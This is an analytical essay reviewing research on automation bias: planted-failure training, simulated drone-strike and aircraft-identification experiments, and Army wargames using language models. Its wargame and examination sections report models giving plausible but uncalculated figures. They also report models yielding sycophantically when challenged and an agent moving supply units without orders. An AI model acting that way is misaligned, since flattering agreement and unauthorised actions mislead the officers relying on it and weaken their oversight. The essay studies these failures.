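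There is a case for planting the first failure soon after trainees can do the task by hand. Trainees who meet an error before learning the system may not recognise it, and can't learn much from it. But a long run of success beforehand may lead them to rely too much on the automation. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment on checking kitchen rules in which people who first saw a correct AI suggestion relied on the AI more than people who first saw a wrong one. No experiment described here compared an early planted failure with a late one.

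Trainees should know that failures will occur, but not which ones or when. Everyone in the Berlin experiments had a general warning, and many still followed the aid when it was wrong, so a warning can't replace experiencing failures. A warning may still help, because the experiments had no unwarned group and so can't rule that out. But it shouldn't be precise, because trainees who know that the next diagnosis is false don't have to detect the error.

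An organisation could test this on its own crews with a design like the one van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) used in *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*. They trained 45 general aviation pilots to diagnose failures in a moving flight simulator. One group had neither foreknowledge nor guidance, another had some guidance but no foreknowledge, and a third had both. Comparing the first two groups isolates much of the effect of an instructor's help, which matters because Hawley thought most Patriot units lacked an expert to correct mistakes.

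### What distrust costs

Some people who often see automation fail will start rejecting its good advice. Training should therefore aim for what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell which advice is correct and follow only that advice.

The Berlin results give a rough idea of how much distrust would cancel the benefit. Suppose planted failures cut the share of wrong diagnoses that people follow by 16 percentage points, as in the second experiment, and that rejecting a correct diagnosis is as bad as following a wrong one.

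| Aid's error rate | Wrong diagnoses in 1,000 | Errors the practice prevents | Extra rejections of correct diagnoses that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 16 | About 1 in 56 |
| 2% | 20 | 3.2 | About 1 in 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.16 | About 1 in 6,000 |

With an aid that errs one time in a thousand, even slight extra suspicion does more harm than good. In general, if e is the aid's error rate and d is the reduction in the share of wrong diagnoses that people follow, the training helps as long as people reject less than d × e ÷ (1 − e) of the correct ones. This limit assumes the two mistakes are equally bad, which they rarely are. If following a wrong diagnosis is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the limit is k times as high. A Patriot instructor would find k hard to estimate because either mistake can kill people.

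Manzey and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. Students who had met a failure didn't take significantly longer to check correct diagnoses than those who hadn't. In the first experiment, warned students who used the aid identified nearly all the faults correctly, so the warning hadn't discouraged them from following good advice. But the results of the second experiment don't include the number of correct diagnoses that students rejected, which is needed for the table.

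Checking also takes time. In the first experiment, students with an aid took 21 to 28 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute in total. Training for such crews has to teach which one or two readings to check first, since opening all of them may take too long.

A course full of planted failures might lead users who are already too cautious to rely on AI even less. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct help, while wrong help misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Skill at answering questions didn't predict skill at using the AI, and some strong teams used it too little.

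### Training people to catch errors by current AI

AutoCAMS has only nine possible faults, and operators can check whether the aid is right with a few readings or control actions. A language model can be wrong in far more ways, and its user may have no equally quick way to check it. If practice protects people only against the kinds of failure they have met, instructors can't plant enough errors to cover all the ways a language model can fail. They could choose errors from a few broad classes, such as false calculations, invented facts and missing constraints, but the Berlin studies don't show whether practice with one invented fact helps people notice another. Even so, van Paassen (2024) argues that training programmes with automation failures will remain necessary when AI arrives in the workplace.

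Knowing about AI may not be enough to keep people from trusting its errors. The medical newsletter AI-Rx describes a test of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to spot their errors and how to keep an independent judgment. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received suggestions without errors, and the other half received deliberate errors in three cases. The newsletter concludes that such training doesn't prevent automation bias, because doctors still anchored on confident advice.

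This conclusion is fair if it means that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but the study doesn't show that the course was useless. All 44 doctors had taken the course, so comparing good and bad suggestions can't show how untrained doctors would have done. A lecture on how models fail is also closer to the warning that every Berlin student received than to the failures that half of them experienced.

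People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience, as Parakh and Feigh found with a naval game. Each player commanded a carrier group with five aircraft. Once a minute, the player had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send to attack and how many to keep for defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to send and another how many to keep. In some of the six games, the advisers were poorly trained. The result depended on several decisions in a row, so a player who lost had to work out which of them had been wrong.

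The 26 players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but often blamed the wrong decision or the wrong adviser. The games were very different from work in a headquarters, and the weak advisers appeared only in the easy games, so their effect is hard to separate from that of difficulty. Still, the misplaced blame explains why feedback was so important in the missed-fault experiment, where students learned exactly which faults the aid had missed. Without such a debrief, a planted failure could make an officer distrust a good system and keep relying on a bad one.

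A wrong all-clear may be especially hard to train against. A commentary by AuntMinnieEurope, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), reports an eye-tracking study from the University of Nottingham. When an AI missed a cancer on a mammogram, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Unlike the Berlin students who opened every reading, these readers looked at the dangerous areas less often and for less time, so they would need practice in completing a search after the machine has reported nothing.

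Changing the task may work better than training in some cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's candidate answers to hard questions adopted wrong ones more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. An army that can arrange work this way has less need to train staff to resist proposals they have already seen.

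Research on military training sometimes replaces the trainee with a model. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an operator and an AI that plan a strike together and learn from each other. The operator is a set of numbers, including expertise, which starts at 0.50, and trust, which starts at 0.40. An equation makes expertise rise with feedback from the AI and fall with mental workload, so the simulation can't show that an officer would learn anything. It can help planners think about what might go wrong when trust collapses. The paper also cites an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which training improved people's understanding of their partner without necessarily improving the team's performance.

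### From students to crews

The Berlin participants were engineering students in their twenties, mostly men, who earned 40 to 70 euros. Manzey and colleagues consider such students fairly similar to the people who operate industrial control systems. The students are less like a tired air-defence crew whose commander is waiting for an answer. An experienced operator might learn less from one planted failure than a student does, after seeing the automation work for years. But the operator might also learn more, because they have a better idea of why the system failed.

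In the second Berlin experiment, the second failure came only half an hour to two hours after the first. The longest gap in the other training experiments was a week, and differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test that followed. Manzey and colleagues warn that habits which take months or years to form in real work had only a few hours to develop in the laboratory.

How long the effect lasts matters because real failures can be rare. The students kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses. At the 2003 rate of one Patriot shootdown per 20,500 sorties, a crew might have to stay vigilant through a thousand times as many uneventful cases. None of these experiments followed people into a job to see whether they stayed vigilant. Regular refreshers would be a reasonable precaution, though the experiments don't show how often crews would need them.

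In AutoCAMS, the readings also always contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so a student who checked them carefully was sure to catch it. In real operations, the evidence can support the machine's error, as the Tornado's silent transponder did.

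## Simulated strike decisions with wrong machine advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers made simulated drone strike decisions with a robot adviser. The robot's advice was random, but the volunteers gave up their own judgment in most of the cases where it disagreed with them. Unlike the students who supervised a spacecraft, these volunteers had no readings to check, so they had to trust either their memory or the robot.

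### A robot that guessed

In the first experiment, 135 students each judged twelve targets. For each target, the student saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried.

To make the decision feel serious, the researchers showed the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. The adviser was a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. It explained that it could make mistakes and that the student had the final say. It then agreed with the student's first answer in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the answer was right. The student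 answered again and decided whether to fire. The students did not learn during the task which answers had been right.

The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults and three virtual robots.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
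| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

That drop in accuracy covers only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, the students kept their answer 98.8% of the time, so their accuracy over all twelve rounds fell less, from 72% to about 63%.

Making the robot more human had little effect on how often people deferred to it. The students deferred to the projection as often as to the physical robot. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that had no human shape, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its advice in a text box. The difference between talking and text was statistically significant but small, and a human shape did not add to it. People might therefore still defer to military software with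 a plain interface.

Twelve rounds are too few to tell whether a robot that disagrees half the time is faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues think the volunteers might have noticed. If a volunteer is right 72% of the time, the robot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree in 32% of rounds (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90), or about four in twelve. They would still disagree six or more times in about one session in six, so even a careful volunteer could not have ruled out that the robot was very good.

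The volunteers also deferred to the robot mainly when they were unsure. Students who changed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Deferring when unsure would have been sensible with a competent adviser, but the volunteers were wrong to assume competence without evidence. The online volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

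### Why a change of mind may be no mistake

With only two possible answers, either the student or the robot is right when they disagree. A student who changes a wrong answer has used the advice well, so the 58.3% is not a rate of automation bias.

We can calculate both kinds of change from the published averages if we assume that the students' first answers were as accurate before disagreements as they were overall. Let x be the percentage of disagreements in which a student gave up a right answer, and y the percentage in which a student gave up a wrong one. Students changed their answers in 58.3% of disagreements, so x + y = 58.3. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, so x − y = 18.3. Therefore x is 38.3 and y is 20.0. The table applies these percentages to 2,000 rounds, with the robot agreeing in half of them.

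| First answer | Robot's advice | Rounds | Kept | Changed | What a change means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 721 | Nearly all | Very few | A right answer lost against the advice |
| Right | Wrong | 721 | 338 | 383 | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | 279 | 79 | 200 | Good use of advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | 279 | Nearly all | Very few | A lucky correction |

About a third of the changes after a disagreement (200 of 583) were improvements. The students changed 72% of their wrong answers but only 53% of their right ones, so they still had some sense of which answers were weak. If they had changed the same number of answers at random, 46% of their final answers would have been right instead of 54%.

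If the same students, with the same habits, had a robot that was right 90% of the time, it would contradict 72 right answers and 251 wrong ones in 1,000 rounds. The students would abandon 38 of those right answers and correct 180 of the wrong ones. They would change their answer after 68% of disagreements, more often than in the real experiment, but their accuracy would rise from 72% to 86%. With these habits, the advice helps whenever the robot is right more than about 66% of the time, assuming it is no more likely to be wrong on the pictures that the students get wrong.

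Deferring to the machine every time can be correct. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are instructed to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can.

The last row of the table shows a danger that a reversal rate does not measure, which is that the robot can confirm a wrong answer. It did so in 279 of the 1,000 agreements. Students who heard the robot agree became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. An analyst whose wrong answer is confirmed has no disagreement to prompt a second look.

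The same calculation doesn't work for the online experiment. It would mean that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite in their statistical model.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) asked who is most likely to follow wrong advice from a machine. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

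After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. They then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Some rounds had no adviser, for comparison.

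Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI tend to be wary. Those who know a little think they understand it but haven't learned where it fails, and those who know a lot can judge when to check it. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The chance that a person switched after advice from the AI followed the predicted pattern:

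| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience (programming and using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Fitting a straight line to these figures would hide the pattern, because the rise and fall largely cancel out. It would also make a little education about AI look harmless, although the people with a little switched most.

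The rise is better supported than the fall. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the 16% for knowledge rests on very few respondents. On the combined index, Horowitz and Kahn's coefficients give the 16% at a score of 1.0, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in their summary table, the same curve gives about 19%, close to its starting value. The simple averages also fall beyond the middle scores, so the fall is probably real, but the best-informed people may be no more reluctant to switch than people who know nothing about AI.

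Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias here, because Horowitz and Kahn combined right and wrong advice in their main analysis. A more useful analysis in their appendix counts only changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with greater background in AI. Compared with the curve, this is better evidence that knowing about AI helps people use its advice, though it is still a correlation.

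The participants were also very bad at the task. When practising without a time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from chance. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, even random advice, and many of them could tell from the feedback that they were guessing. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18% of the AI's suggestions, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Some of their apparent trust in the AI was probably a reasonable lack of confidence in their own answers.

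### From volunteers to real targeting

Holbrook and colleagues wanted a decision with grave stakes and missing information, in which people had to decide again without first learning whether they had been right. They say they did not intend to model how armed forces identify targets. They tested the pictures beforehand to make sure the task was difficult but possible. Volunteers who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their answer than those who had first seen enemies, which the researchers cite as evidence that people took the task seriously. They also argue that better AI will not eliminate the problem, because the truth needed to train and test a system is often hard to establish in war.

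This is a good defence of their main claim that people who are unsure will readily defer to a machine they know little about, but it doesn't justify applying the 58% or the 18 points to a real targeting team.

The random advice is the greatest obstacle to applying the experiment to real strike decisions. An army should notice in testing that a system is right only half the time when choosing between two answers. The experiment is more relevant to a system that did well in tests and was then used in conditions it wasn't built for, because its users would have a reason to expect good advice. How much accuracy they would lose depends on how far the system's performance had fallen, which can't be measured in a laboratory.

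Holbrook's volunteers could not look at the symbol again, while an analyst can often replay a video or ask for another source. A second look or another source should make wrong advice easier to reject, provided the analyst uses it and takes in what it shows. The volunteers also had no training, and the spacecraft experiments suggest that even one planted failure might have made them more careful.

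The experiments had no command structure, which could bias the results in either direction. A second officer may catch a mistake or, as aboard the Vincennes, pass it on as new evidence. No real lives were at stake, and it is unclear whether real deaths would make people more careful with a machine's advice or more eager to share the decision with it. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress increases trust, but admit that their task was not particularly stressful.

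Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the public more strongly, arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently, and that experts' decisions are often little better than other people's. But their later research contradicts the claim that the public would do it no differently. In practice rounds of the same task, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for members of the public of similar age and education.

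Neither experiment tested a large workload. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) uses illustrative figures to compare a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. A person who examines the first recommendation of the day carefully may not do the same for the fiftieth.

### Cadets and Israeli soldiers

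*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the closest thing to a military replication of the aircraft experiment, although its participants were future officers. The study tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where enough of the aircraft was visible to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong suggestion in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

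About half of the suggestions were wrong, so the rates roughly double when only those are counted. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets had an 8% chance of following a wrong suggestion and the public an 18% chance. The cadets also showed a sign of calibrated trust by switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% and 4.6%), while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

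The study can't show that military education caused the difference. The public respondents came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets had more background in AI and volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Defense One (2026) reported the result as a lower tendency to trust "a mistaken chatbot", but the adviser was an algorithm that gave a single identification and could not give supporting arguments.

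Kahn and colleagues also report high rates of algorithm aversion, 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. They define aversion as rejecting correct advice. The four-case table shows why these figures are doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them. That makes about 519 easy rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, about 200 of their 229 supposed cases of aversion would be of this kind.

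A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, tested people already in military service with a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations from the system reduced the aversion.

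Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal scholars often assume it without testing for it, but also warns against relying too much on a single study.

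The study is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers will automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they will catch the machine's mistakes. A soldier can approve fewer strikes from the AI than from an intelligence officer and still approve the wrong ones. Explanations would close this gap in approvals whether they persuaded soldiers to accept good recommendations or bad ones. To tell which, researchers would need to know which recommendations were right, and count approvals and rejections separately for right and wrong recommendations.

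Other recent military research also points towards caution, but it relies on what people say. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, US officers rated invented AI weapons for a war against a major power and questioned the merits of working with them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, found that nobody with a robot adviser reported blindly following it. Few people would admit to that, and some might not know they had done it, just as most of the spacecraft students who misread their instruments didn't know they had.

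In these studies, military participants didn't simply accept a machine's recommendations. None of the studies repeated Holbrook's task, so they don't contradict his result. The cadets could check the advice against the picture in front of them, while Holbrook's volunteers had only a fading memory of a symbol. This alone might explain much of the difference in results.

Evidence from real operations is disputed. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage a reader quoted on Schneier's blog, mentions reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target from Lavender, an AI system that searches for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approval were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, commanders had largely decided how far to trust Lavender before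 any operator saw a recommendation, and experiments on individual operators can't test that decision.

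## The Army War College games with a language model, 2025

In three exercises between May and July 2025, the US Army War College gave officers a language model to plan with. The officers had far more time than the volunteers in the strike experiments, and they could consult colleagues. The mistakes in the model's advice were ones it generated, not ones planted for the exercises.

### What the May game found

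William Barry and Aaron Wilcox described the first exercise in "Centaur in Training", a US Army War College *Issue Paper*. The "centaur" is a person and a machine working as a pair. The exercise was a week-long game at secret level for US Army North, the army's headquarters for defending the homeland, and it used Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant. Barry and Wilcox wrote that the army still lacked a generative AI tool it could trust, despite the effort spent on finding one.

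The game exposed Donovan's weaknesses in calculation, geography and memory. Wilcox and Pfaff explain that when planners asked how long a movement would take, it gave a plausible figure instead of calculating one, and that it didn't recall earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory.

All three weaknesses affect whether a plan is feasible, which is hard to judge from how well it reads. Suppose a model proposes three moves through one port, each needing 400 tonnes of supplies a day, and the port can handle 900. The port can support any two of the moves, but all three need 1,200 tonnes. An officer who checks the plan paragraph by paragraph will miss the shortage. Finding it requires adding up the totals, and Donovan couldn't be relied on to do that.

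### From an early request to "okay"

Because of the May results, the organisers of the 18 July game discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset. They allowed it during an early phase, and the players immediately asked it for solutions. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say whether the team had a plan of its own by then to compare with Donovan's.

The plan looked valid but did not account for limited resources. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, it then anchored the team's thinking. Anchoring is a particular danger in a staff because specialists start filling in details as soon as they have a plan, so replacing it means discarding everyone's work.

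The players took half an hour to realise that they didn't have the resources for the plan. One member then answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf treat the remark as deference to Donovan, and they say that automation bias delayed the changes the team needed. The remark could also have been an officer's excuse for nobody having checked the plan. That would be blurred responsibility rather than automation bias, and a debrief would have to deal with it differently.

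The sequence is believable, but it can't show how much Donovan contributed. A confident colonel's first plan might have anchored the team just as firmly. People are also reluctant to abandon a plan they have spent half an hour on, whoever wrote it. Wilcox and Metcalf call the players the "human-augmented" team, which suggests there was another kind of team, but they give no results for one without the tool.

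A better comparison would give some teams the flawed plan from Donovan, give others the same plan under a fellow officer's name, and have the rest write their own. The organisers would time how long each team took to notice the shortage and then to change its plan. If the teams with Donovan's plan were slower to change it than those with the officer's, the machine's authority would be a good explanation. If both were equally slow, the problem would be that teams stick to a first plan whoever it comes from.

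Scale AI, which makes Donovan, complains in *Agentic Warfare* that military experiments with AI produce too little comparative evidence. The company wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without the tools. It has a commercial interest in more such wargames, but the comparison could show that its product doesn't help.

The July game also provides almost no evidence of how often officers defer. With one team observed and one case of deference, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Wilcox and Metcalf probably chose the incident because it was striking, so even that range implies more certainty than the evidence supports. They describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential".

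### The missing island

In the exercise on 1 July, army strategists on their basic course had to draft American policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan gave an initial recommendation, but the students' final one was much less aggressive. They evidently didn't feel bound by the machine's first answer, although it may still have influenced them in ways that are impossible to detect from a single class.

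When the students had finished, the lead facilitator pointed out that their proposal left out Taiwan. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor Donovan had mentioned the island. This was a serious gap, because a cyberattack might be preparation for a blockade or an invasion.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from this that language models reason inductively, by predicting from past observations, while command requires abductive reasoning, which they define as making inferences about problems that have no precedent. In their view, the models lack this ability by design, and prompting cannot supply it.

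The exercise is poor evidence for that claim, because Taiwan is hardly an unprecedented subject. People have written about it at great length in connection with war between China and the United States, and the large amounts of text used to train a model would include the subject many times, so Donovan failed to bring up something familiar. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report what the students typed, or whether anybody asked what the attack might be for.

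Missing Taiwan does not show that Donovan is incapable of abductive reasoning, because the students missed it too. The facilitator had a simpler explanation, that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. If that is right, several classes had been making the same omission, and Donovan failed to correct it.

One failure can't establish that a model is unable to do something, although one success would refute that claim. The college could run the scenario fifty times with the model alone and ask about China's purpose in half of the runs. If the model mentioned Taiwan only when asked, officers would learn to ask that question. If it never mentioned Taiwan, Wilcox and Metcalf would have a much stronger case, though only for one model and one topic.

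The exercise shows that a model may not protect a group from its own blind spot, even though people often recommend these tools as a source of ideas that a staff has overlooked. The students and Donovan worked from the same scenario, and their agreement was not evidence that the list of issues was complete.

The lesson depended on the facilitator, who knew from earlier classes what was missing. Without the facilitator's comment, the students could have left thinking they had improved on the machine's draft, which in one respect they had. On 18 July the players discovered the flaw themselves, but the researchers watching noted the remark about the machine and connected it with the delay. Without that connection, the team might have remembered only that it had started with a bad plan. Facilitators therefore need to record what the model proposed and when the team first doubted it, because players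 who have just rescued a game may not remember either accurately.

### The staff college's opposite result

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal, describes a wargame that the college ran on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 student officers spent three days planning a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. They then entered each turn's moves into a spreadsheet, and an AI agent worked out the results. In the sixth turn, the agent identified a critical fuel shortage at a staging base before the officers responsible for supplies had recognised it.

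The college had prepared for the kinds of weakness that the May game exposed:

| Weakness of Donovan in May | What the staff college provided in November |
|---|---|
| Unreliable calculation | Tables of missile probabilities, which officers also used to check the results |
| Poor reasoning about geography | A map divided into numbered and lettered squares |
| Poor memory of earlier exchanges | A large store of scenario documents, and prompts to restore the context when the agent's working memory filled up |

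The order of work also differed. In July the officers reacted to a plan the machine had written, while in November they wrote the plans themselves and the machine tested them, so no initial machine plan could anchor their thinking. This fits Wilcox and Metcalf's advice that people should think about a problem before putting it to an AI. But the two games differed in so many other ways that the improvement can't be credited to the order alone.

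The staff college mainly measured speed. The two groups using AI completed nine turns in total in less than three hours, while teams working by hand in parallel completed one or two each. The article claims a fivefold increase. If the nine turns were split about evenly between the two groups, each played four or five, which is two to five times as many as a team without AI, so the claimed increase is at the top of the range.

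The article also counts the nine turns as 900 because the agent ran hundreds of random trials within each one. Repeating a calculation with different random numbers shows the spread of results under one set of assumptions. It doesn't give the officers 900 decisions to make, and any error in the assumptions affects every trial.

The officers did have to correct those assumptions. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated the size of missile salvos, revised optimistic estimates of losses, and stopped supply units from moving without orders. They had only two hours of training in prompting and overriding the agent, so their corrections are encouraging evidence that officers can challenge a model when they have something to check it against.

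However, the published account does not report how many errors the officers missed. Each turn's results ran to about 800 to 1,200 words, which would take one person three to five minutes to read at 240 words a minute, but the officers' review lasted 60 to 90 seconds. The groups may have divided up the reading or done it before the review. Planting a few errors in the results would have made it possible to count how many of them the officers accepted.

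The article reports that the AI-assisted groups found 40% more risks and branches, and that senior observers compared their plans to the work of an experienced headquarters. It doesn't explain who counted the risks, whether the extra ones were important, or whether the observers knew which groups had used AI. Instructors and students at the college wrote the article, and they use it to argue that the college should use AI by default in all its planning exercises. The fuel shortage is good evidence that such a system can help, but the claim that it makes better planners needs an independent comparison.

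Other students at the college disagreed openly with a model. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group that had no intelligence officer and used Anthropic's Claude to judge which of five plans the enemy was following. After 40 reports, Claude gave one plan a probability of 60 to 65% and another 30 to 35%. The students thought it had given too little weight to bridging equipment, which pointed towards the plan it ranked second. They kept their own judgment and let Claude keep its assessment as a contrary view.

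Noll, one of the students, believes that arguing with Claude deepened the group's understanding. The article doesn't report which plan the enemy was following, so readers can't tell whether the students were right to disagree. It does show that officers don't always accept what a fluent language model tells them.

In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Thad Weist describes another exercise, at the staff college where he teaches, in which a model played a corps headquarters for 61 students. Intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages grew to an average of 20. Weist counts this as added depth, though he also warns of long but shallow products and of automation bias. Much of what the model reported, such as the damage inflicted by neighbouring divisions, was invented for the exercise. The students had no independent facts to check it against,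 so they could practise using a headquarters' reports but had little chance to practise catching false ones.

### Four models before the examiners

The most favourable evidence about the models themselves came from the War College's own faculty. In February and March 2026, Boyce and colleagues gave the college's oral examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, and all four passed. Examiners chose two or three questions from the official list of twelve, listened to spoken answers and asked follow-up questions. They marked each model on its integration of ideas from the course, strategic thinking and communication.

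Claude averaged 3.98 on the college's scale, where an A is 4.0 and a B is 3.0. ChatGPT and Grok averaged 3.38, and Gemini averaged 3.28. The models had received none of the college's course materials. One examiner said some of the performances were among the best in five years, while another said one model barely passed.

The grades have some weaknesses. All eight examiners knew they were questioning machines, and one examiner, Metcalf, had co-written the article on Donovan's failures. Boyce and colleagues propose that future examiners mark anonymous transcripts. One of ChatGPT's scores was a B−, which would have been a failure if the whole panel had agreed on it, because a student needs at least a B in every category.

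These results make Wilcox and Metcalf's strongest claim harder to defend. Boyce and colleagues think that unscripted follow-up questions test something closer to abductive reasoning than a fixed list of questions does, and the models answered them well enough to pass. Boyce and colleagues still present their findings as support for Wilcox and Metcalf, because the models struggled to defend their positions. All the models tended to give way when challenged. Claude, for example, replied "Of course. You're right" when an examiner challenged it about a planning error.

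That tendency should worry an officer who relies on a model to check a plan. Suppose half of a staff's plans are sound, and a model approves 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones. Its approval then raises the probability that a plan is sound from 50% to only 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75). The rates are invented, but they show why "the machine said it was okay" may be very weak evidence, even when the machine has extensive knowledge of strategy. Asking the model to list everything the plan consumes, then comparing the totals with what is available, would be a much better test.

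The examination measured knowledge and conversation, so a pass doesn't contradict what happened in July, when the problem was how a team used a plausible answer. A pass also doesn't show that any of the four models would have noticed the shortage of resources.

### Breaking models before using them

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to make models fail in training before using them in operations. They argue that officers have to see a model fail before they can appreciate its limits, and that an unfamiliar event in war could make it fail badly and without warning. They also want the officer, rather than the machine, to brief the plan and answer for it. If using AI begins to erode a staff's understanding of its own plan, they recommend that the staff stop using it for a while.

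Controlled studies of planted failures make the case for breaking models stronger than it would be from the July games alone. They found that experiencing an error makes people check more carefully, at least for errors of the same kind. The July team's experience is consistent with this, as its organisers had discouraged early use of Donovan and the players turned to it as soon as they could.

An instructor could start with a movement table whose correct answer the class has already worked out by hand. The class could then ask the model for a plan that needs more ships than the scenario provides, and later for a policy paper whose scenario omits an obvious regional issue. Some tasks should be ones the model does well, because officers who had seen only failures might have dismissed the warning about fuel in November, and the base would have run short.

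Classes will also have to repeat the exercise, because the failures change as models do. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, the model behind Donovan in July, with several newer generations. Many current systems can run a program to do their arithmetic, so a demonstration that relies on a wrong sum may soon fail to produce one and teach the class to trust the tool too much. The human part of the July failure may last longer, because users have fewer reasons to check a model that makes fewer mistakes. The officer who defended a flawed plan from GPT-4o could find it harder to doubt a better-written one.

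A model's makers can also learn what to repair when players break it in a wargame, which is why Wilcox and Pfaff call such games a stress test. The Pentagon programme that paid for the Donovan licences couldn't pay for further development, so Donovan's performance did not improve after the War College identified its faults in May, according to Wilcox and Pfaff.

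## The Air Force experiments comparing human and machine plans, 2025–2026

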